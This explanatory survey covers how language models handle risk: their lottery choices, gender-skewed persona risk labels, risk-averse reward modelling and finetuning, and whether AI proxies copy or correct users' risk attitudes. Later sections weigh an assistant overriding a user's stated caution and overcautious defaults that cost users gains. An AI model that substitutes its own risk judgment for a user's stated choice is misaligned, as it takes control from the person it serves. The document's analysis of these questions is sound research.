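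Wang and colleagues then trained models to follow chosen utility functions, using lottery choices generated from those functions. Including up to 40 example choices in the prompt did not help, but direct preference optimisation did. The trained models picked the option that the target function favoured in 85% to 98% of new lotteries. One of the functions was prospect theory's, with payoffs below $500 counted as losses, so a model can learn to imitate loss aversion if the training data contain it. A Qwen model trained to seek risk in lotteries also became clearly more willing to take risks on questions about money, but changed much less on questions about health, ethics, leisure and social life.

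All these models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently. The models also did not keep their winnings or bear their losses, so the studies measure how they answer questions about gambles. Those answers matter when a user asks a model for advice or lets it decide.

### Predicting a person's risk attitude

An assistant that advises people with different risk preferences should be able to recommend a bond to one and shares to another. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, propose a Risk Disparity Score to evaluate whether a model's responses show an appropriate level of risk aversion or risk seeking for each persona. They find that models do reasonably well in simple situations and worse on complex economic decisions.

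An earlier version of the paper, by Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), describes three experiments with 400 fictional people, half men and half women, aged between 20 and 60. One is a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert and follows the stock market. The researchers had a separate language model write a profile of each person, then gave the profiles to Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

When Liu and colleagues asked the models directly about each person's attitude to risk, Llama labeled 94.5% of the women risk averse but only 24.5% of the men. OLMo's figures were 90% and 16%. Both models also labeled older people risk averse more often. The researchers count this as a success because earlier research found that women and older people are more cautious on average. But an average difference doesn't mean nearly all women are cautious. A woman who enjoys risk would usually get the wrong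 label, and an assistant that relied on it would give her the wrong advice.

In the next task, the models divided $10 between shares and government bonds on each person's behalf. The differences were smaller but in the same direction. Llama put $6.33 into shares for the average man and $5.11 for the average woman. It put in $6.51 for people in their twenties and $4.31 for people in their fifties.

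The models did not choose between gambles and sure amounts as each person would. Liu and colleagues used these choices to estimate prospect-theory parameters. Llama's loss aversion was 0.52 for men and 0.49 for women, so it gave losses only about half the weight of gains. OLMo's was about 1.03 for both men and women. Brown and colleagues found an average of 1.96 in real people, so the models got the typical level wrong, and they barely distinguished between people. Llama could label a woman risk averse and then make choices for her that gave losses less weight than gains.

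To correct this, Liu and colleagues labelled each person risk-seeking, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They paired a statement that matched the label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles," with one that didn't. They then used direct preference optimisation to make the matching statement more likely for that person. According to the published abstract, this improved the parameters related to losses.

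A language model supplied the labels by answering the direct question in the first experiment. Training on them makes the model's choices more consistent with its own guesses, including the guess that almost every woman avoids risk. It can't make those guesses more accurate, because the labels don't record real people's choices. Any score for how well a response suits an invented person has the same limitation, since that person has no true attitude to compare the response with.

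Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, asked versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and several open models to assess the investment risk appetite of constructed user profiles. The scores varied significantly with attributes such as country and gender.

A stronger test would describe real people to a model and compare its predictions with the gambles those people chose. The model would have to predict more accurately than a simple rule that uses only age and sex. Since Pedroni and colleagues found that people's risk attitudes differ from task to task, the model should also predict choices in a specific task rather than a general level of caution.

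### Disagreement that a single score leaves out

Developers can also make a model cautious on purpose, usually by changing how training uses the reward model's scores. One reason is that an ordinary reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show whether annotators agreed about that answer.

Suppose 70% of annotators find answer A 1 point better than answer B, while the other 30% find it harmful and 10 points worse. On average, A is worse by 2.3 points. But if each annotator picks the answer they prefer, A wins 70% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.85 higher than B.

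In 2023, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved a general version of this result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects annotators' choices but is missing from the reward model's inputs, such as who the annotator is or what instructions they received. If annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, ordinary preference learning ranks each answer by its Borda count, the average share of comparisons it would win against each other answer.

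A Borda count can rank one answer above another that most people prefer. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If the data had not included C, the model would have scored A higher.

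Siththaranjan and colleagues' alternative is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. In one version, each answer has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that an annotator prefers answer 1 is

$$P(1\succ 2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the scores into bins and predicts a probability for each bin.

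A developer can then compare answers by a low quantile instead of the mean. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3 has a 1% quantile of about −5.0, while an answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a 1% quantile of about −0.2. Under this cautious rule, the developer would choose the second answer despite its lower mean.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on chatbot data that combined two sets of comparisons, one judged for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. The model's input did not indicate which standard the annotators had used. A detailed reply to a dangerous request rates well on helpfulness but very badly on harmlessness. Ranking replies by a low quantile of the predicted scores made the reward model less likely to favour harmful replies to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Its judgements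 of helpfulness remained about as accurate.

The predicted spread measures disagreement only indirectly. An answer whose score has a mean and standard deviation of 1 wins 84% of comparisons with an answer whose score is fixed at 0, and so does an answer whose mean and standard deviation are both 2. Only comparisons with other answers can distinguish the two. A wide spread may also reflect careless annotators. Using a very low quantile also gives small groups great influence, which is useful when they have noticed a danger but not when they merely dislike a frank answer.

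### Training on the worst scores

In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models*, posted in January 2025, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues instead build caution into the reinforcement-learning stage. They apply conditional value at risk to the rewards of the model's own responses, so training raises the average of the lowest fraction $\alpha$ of rewards.

Suppose one policy scores 5 on 80% of its responses and −4 on the other 20%, while another always scores 2. The averages are 3.2 and 2, so ordinary training favors the first policy. With $\alpha$ = 20%, the values are −4 and 2, so risk-averse training favors the second.

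A model trained only on its worst responses would have few successful examples to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore begin with all the responses in each batch and gradually narrow training to the lowest-scoring share. They tested the method on changing the sentiment of text and on avoiding toxic language, and report that the models were better at avoiding toxic outputs and could still generate useful text.

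Random variation in the scores comes from the prompts as well as the responses. If a fifth of the prompts are provocative, they may produce almost all of the worst fifth of the scores. Training then concentrates on difficult prompts, which suits the aim of preventing rare toxic replies. This training doesn't account for uncertainty about what happens to a user who follows the model's advice.

### Concave reward transformations

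Another approach is to pass each score through a concave function, one that flattens as the score rises. In 2024, Zihao Wang, Nagpal and colleagues proposed such a function in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*:

$$u=\log\sigma\big(r-r_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference score for the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ is the chance that people prefer the response to one with the reference score. With a reference score of 0, improving a response from −2 to 0 adds 1.43 to the transformed reward, while improving it from 0 to 2 adds only 0.57.

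Training therefore emphasizes improving bad responses over improving good ones. The policy also gains less reward from exploiting errors in the reward model that produce extremely high scores. When developers add the transformed scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, a response needs to be reasonably good at both, since a high score on one can't make up for a very low score on the other. In experiments that trained models for both qualities, adding the transformed scores gave substantially better results than adding the original ones.

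The transformation never changes which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. It affects training because training averages scores and weighs them against a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose two responses to a prompt are equally likely at first and score 4 and 2. With a penalty weight of 1, the best policy for the original scores gives the better response 7.4 times as often as the other. The best policy for the transformed scores gives it only 1.1 times as often. For scores of −2 and −4, the ratio falls only from 7.4 to 6.6.

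### Caution about scores and caution about outcomes

All three methods respond to variation in scores, which may be unrelated to variation in outcomes. Suppose a user asks how to invest $10,000, and the model can recommend either a government bond or shares in one small company. Half the annotators think the bond is excellent advice and half think it is too timid, while all of them think the shares are fairly good advice.

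| | Bond | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from the two halves of the annotators | 5 and −1 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Average score | 2 | 1.5 |
| Score from the less favourable half | −1 | 1.5 |
| Average after the log-sigmoid transformation | −0.66 | −0.20 |
| What the user ends up with | $10,300 for certain | An even chance of $20,000 or $2,000 |

Averaging the scores puts the bond ahead. Judging each investment by the less favourable half of its scores puts the shares ahead, as does transforming each half's score before averaging. These "risk-averse" methods recommend the riskier investment here because the annotators disagree about the bond and agree about the shares. A user with square-root utility would value the shares at about $8,660 and prefer the bond. If the reward model supplied only the average scores of 2 and 1.5, a concave transformation would leave the bond ahead, but only because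 it preserves the order of the scores.

Caution about reward scores can match caution about outcomes if each score applies to one possible result of the advice. For instance, if annotators scored many simulated results of buying shares, a low quantile of those scores would correspond to a bad outcome for the user. The developer would still have to choose a level of caution that suits that user.

The developer would also need to know whether the scores already include some caution. Suppose a user has square-root utility and the scores accurately represent it. If the assistant averages the scores, its certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 or nothing is $25, the same as the user's. If the developer first takes the square root of each score to make the assistant risk averse, the certainty equivalent falls to $6.25. The assistant would then turn down the gamble for a sure $10, although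 the user would rather gamble.

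## Acting on a person's behalf: copying or correcting risk attitudes

An assistant that knows a user's attitude to risk still has to decide whether to act on it. Suppose Nora has $20,000 in savings. Her assistant can leave the money alone or put it into an investment that has a 75% chance of gaining $10,000 and otherwise loses $10,000. The assistant asks what chance of a gain would make the investment exactly as good as leaving the money alone, and Nora says 90%.

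Prospect theory can explain this answer. Suppose ending up with $10,000 has a utility of 0 for Nora, and ending up with $30,000 has a utility of 1. Suppose also that her present $20,000 has a utility of 0.65, because she would need some of it if she lost her job. A gain then adds 0.35 and a loss subtracts 0.65. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, she gives a 90% chance of a gain a weight of 0.71 and a 10% chance of a loss a weight of 0.17, and she counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. The gain therefore contributes 0.71 × 0.35, or 0.25, and the loss subtracts 2.25 × 0.17 × 0.65, also 0.25.

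The assistant could copy Nora's choices, correct them for loss aversion and probability weighting, or ignore her attitudes and maximise expected money:

| Policy | Chance of a gain needed to invest | If the chance is 75% | If the chance is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | Keeps the savings | Keeps the savings |
| Correct | 65% | Invests | Keeps the savings |
| Expected money | 50% | Invests | Invests |

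The correcting assistant is still more cautious than the one that considers only money, because it keeps the curvature of Nora's utility function. Loss aversion alone would raise the chance she requires from 65% to 81%, and probability weighting alone would raise it to 74%.

### Caution as something a person reasonably wants

Copying is easiest to defend if Nora's caution is not a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* that a rational person can be more cautious than expected utility theory allows. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains her theory by rewriting expected utility as the utility of the worst outcome plus a series of possible improvements, each multiplied by the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak passes each of these chances through a function $r$, which represents the person's attitude to risk. With outcomes ordered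 from worst to best, the rule that Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of *Risk and Rationality*, sets out is equivalent to

$$\mathrm{REU}=u(x_1)+\sum_{i=2}^{n} r(P_i)\,\big[u(x_i)-u(x_{i-1})\big],$$

where $P_i$ is the chance of getting $x_i$ or something better. This is risk-weighted expected utility. The function $r$ rises continuously from 0 at impossibility to 1 at certainty. If $r(p)=p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility, while $r(p)=p^2$ describes someone who cares more about the worse outcomes.

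With the squared function, the investment is worth 0.75², or 0.56, to Nora. Keeping her savings is worth 0.65, so she should keep them unless the chance of a gain is above 81%. The function describes how much a possible improvement counts when she can't be sure of getting it, even if she knows the chance is 75%.

The same function can justify the switch that many of the money managers made between the two Dow Jones problems. Suppose the event in which the bet pays nothing has a 5% chance, the event in which it pays $75,000 has a 35% chance, and $75,000 has 1.5 times the utility of $25,000. In the first problem, the bet is then worth 0.96 and the certain money is worth 1. In the second, the bet is worth 0.18 and the alternative is worth 0.16.

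*Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (Thoma, 2022) describes a rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. The gamble saves more people on average, yet Thoma thinks that choosing the certain rescue is neither irrational nor immoral. Because every life is equally valuable, this choice is hard to explain with a curved utility function. If she is right, people who agree on the odds and the value of each outcome can still reasonably choose differently.

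This doesn't show that all of Nora's caution is reasonable. Her answer of 90% would also fit Buchak's theory, with the same utilities, if $r(p)$ were about $p^4$. But someone with that function would value an even chance of an improvement at only 6% of the improvement. The assistant cannot tell from a single answer how much of her caution is a considered attitude and how much is bias. The theory is also still developing, and Easwaran (2026) extends it in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*.

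### Correcting the stated utilities

The case for correcting starts from a distinction between how people should decide and how they answer questions. An analyst who accepts expected utility theory as a guide to good decisions may also use it to interpret Nora's answer, and so conclude that her savings have a utility of 0.90. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, argue that this builds her biases into the advice. They instead use prospect theory to interpret the answer and expected utility theory to make the recommendation.

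Nora's 90% is called a probability equivalent. The correction assumes that she takes the sure option as her reference point, so that success is a gain and failure a loss. If her answer is $p$, the corrected utility of the sure option is

$$U=\frac{w^+(p)}{w^+(p)+\lambda\,w^-(1-p)},$$

where $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the weighting functions for gains and losses and $\lambda$ is loss aversion. This turns 0.90 into 0.65. The assistant then compares 0.65 with the investment's expected utility, calculated from the true probability.

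Certainty equivalents need a different correction. With this method, people seem to take the worst outcome as their reference point, so they see no losses, and the corrected utility is $w^+(p)$. In their experiment, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker found that the corrections removed the discrepancies between the two methods.

*If nudge cannot be applied* (Li, Li and Wakker, 2013) describes a doctor who must decide at once whether to treat an unconscious patient with impaired vision. Treatment restores perfect vision 90% of the time and otherwise causes blindness. The patient has said that he would need a 91% chance of success to accept treatment. Among 10,000 similar patients, probability equivalents also average 91%, but a method based on certainty equivalents puts the required chance at 85%.

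Li and colleagues would treat the patient even if the doctor knew only the patient's own answer of 91%, because earlier studies consistently found that probability equivalents are the higher of the two and contain most of the bias. Applying the corrections of Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker to these numbers gives 0.67 and 0.65, both well below 0.90. An opponent of paternalism can reply that other people's biases do not show that this patient is biased. If he meant exactly what he said, the doctor has exposed him to a risk of blindness that he rejected.

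The corrections also depend on parameters that nobody has measured for Nora. Even the two lottery-based medians from Pedroni and colleagues' experiment lead to different advice. A loss aversion of 1.64 gives Nora a corrected utility of 0.72, so the assistant invests, while 1.36 gives a utility just above 0.75, so it keeps her savings. Bleichrodt and L’Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size*, reject the claim that loss aversion disappears when stakes are small. Their result would support correcting her answers about small gambles too.

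Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend their correction for cases where an analyst cannot work through the biases with the person. An assistant usually can, and it can also ask a better question, one in which both options are risky. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, tested five methods on 65 students and found that prospect theory improved on expected utility when one option was certain, but not when both were risky. The assistant might therefore ask Nora what chance of $30,000 would be as good as a 35% chance of $20,000, with $10,000 otherwise in both cases. An answer of about 23% would imply a utility of about 0.65 for $20,000, without any correction.

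Suppose that after this conversation Nora lowers her required chance from 90% to 70%. Going by her first answer, the assistant should keep the savings; going by her second, it should invest them. Sunstein (2024) defends the standard he developed with Richard Thaler, that interventions should make people better off "as judged by themselves", but acknowledges that it is unclear whether to use their judgements from before or after the intervention. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, objects that Thaler and Sunstein switch between a broad reading of the standard, which no longer rules out paternalism, and a more meaningful one that covers fewer cases. An assistant could satisfy the broad reading too easily by explaining until Nora agrees with it. It should at least explain the case for both options and let her keep her first answer.

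### Whether anticipated regret should count

Part of Nora's caution may come from the regret she expects to feel if the investment fails. Suppose she expects it to lower the utility of losing by a further 0.6. With her corrected utility of 0.65, she would then need a 78% chance of a gain, so she would refuse the investment at 75%.

One view is that Nora's regret is a real harm. Regret is unpleasant whether or not it is justified, and an assistant that ignores it leaves out part of what will happen to her. The opposing view is that people who regret a reasonable gamble confuse bad luck with a bad decision. If the investment was worth making, its failure does not change that, and an adviser should help Nora see this instead of giving up good opportunities to protect her from regret.

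Both views can be partly right. The assistant can reject the belief that she chose badly and still count the distress she will feel. People tend to overestimate how much distress they will feel, so the assistant may need to count less than she predicts. If it counts half the predicted amount, the chance of success she needs falls to 73%, and the investment is worth making. She might also regret keeping her savings if she later learned that the investment had succeeded, which would lower the required chance further.

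Regret also complicates the correction for loss aversion. If some of the gap between 65% and 90% comes from real regret, the formula removes that regret along with the bias. The assistant would have to ask about regret separately and add it back without counting it twice.

### Proxies and tools

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report funded by OpenAI, applies this choice to AI agents that act with little supervision. A proxy agent represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is meant to produce good results, and its developer sets its attitude to risk or offers a few versions to choose from.

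Whether an agent should copy or correct a person's risk attitudes depends partly on why those attitudes matter. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a financial adviser who secretly makes a reckless bet with a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. The client has lost nothing if caution is only a way of getting money, but has lost something despite the profit if they also mind being exposed to the risk. The choice also depends on the agent's role. An assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in Nora's name misrepresents her if it is much bolder than she is, whereas nobody expects an investment fund to act as she would.

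A proxy has to learn its user's attitude to risk. It could imitate the user's past behaviour, follow direct instructions or fit a preference model to the user's choices. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn against treating any formal theory of risk as the truth when fitting such a model, and against assuming that hypothetical choices predict real ones. They suggest that after a bad result, the proxy could tell the user how likely that result was (say, 20%) and ask whether to keep making decisions like that, instead of only asking the user to rate the result.

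A tool is easier to test and describe in advance. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a brokerage's table of model portfolios. Between 1970 and 2014, $10,000 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a maximum loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a maximum loss of 44%. A travel assistant could similarly report how often its cautious and bold versions miss flights and how long their users wait at airports.

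Many designs fall between these two. A developer can copy users' attitudes but refuse extreme ones, such as a wish for a self-driving car to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. A developer can also start with a default and adjust it partway to each user. Buchak proposes that the default be the most cautious reasonable attitude, unless we know that the person's attitude is different. For example, a carpool driver may make the passengers late by stopping to repair the seatbelts, but needs their permission to drive without working seatbelts. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that missing a gain also harms people. If Nora would have accepted the investment, an overcautious default costs her $5,000 on average. Treating that as less serious than exposing her to a loss already assumes a strong aversion to risk.

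Developers share responsibility for what the agent does, whichever design they choose. In 2018, an Uber test car warned its operator 0.2 seconds before it hit and killed a pedestrian. Uber had disabled an automatic braking system, but only the operator faced charges. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a person's approval counts only if they have enough time and information to judge. A button that lets Nora approve an investment seconds before the assistant makes it would shift the blame to her without giving her much control.

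### One system acting for many people

Copying each user's risk attitude can also conflict with what is best for users as a group. Thoma distinguishes an agent that acts for an individual user from one that acts for a developer or regulator, who can set the behaviour of many agents at once. She argues that an agent acting for a developer or regulator should be risk neutral in each choice, because this almost certainly gives better results over many choices.

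Suppose 10,000 users face Nora's decision, and their investments succeed or fail independently. If the assistant invests for all of them, each with a 75% chance of success, about 7,500 gain and 2,500 lose, for a net gain of about $50 million. The developer faces almost no risk, but Nora still has a 25% chance of losing $10,000, and the other users' gains do not help her. If everyone agreed to share the results, she would almost certainly end up with about $25,000 and would have little reason to refuse. Without such an agreement, the developer's low risk across all users is a poor reason to override her.

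Risk neutrality about money also differs from risk neutrality about welfare. If the chance of a gain is 60%, investing for all 10,000 users earns an average of $2,000 each. But if they all share Nora's corrected utilities, average utility falls from 0.65 to 0.60. A developer who cares about users' welfare should therefore average their utilities, even when their total money is almost certain to rise.

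The argument for pooling is stronger when the risks fall on other people. In another of Thoma's examples, a self-driving car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3% chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1% chance of killing two. She thinks many drivers would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. Over a million such situations, that choice would kill about 3,000 people instead of 2,000. A regulator has good reason to require the lane change, but that makes it harder to hold individual owners responsible for a choice they would not have made.

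Pooling can also happen within one person's life. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750 but accept 100 of them. The average gain is $125 per toss, and the chance of losing money over 100 tosses is about 7%. An assistant that makes many small decisions for Nora could therefore follow her caution about the total while taking more risk in each decision.

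None of this holds if the users' risks are correlated. If the assistant puts all 10,000 users' money into the same fund, there is a 25% chance that they all lose at once, for a total of $100 million. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite crashes in markets dominated by high-frequency trading as an example of the damage that fast, numerous and correlated systems can do. A developer in this position may need to be more cautious than any single user would ask it to be.
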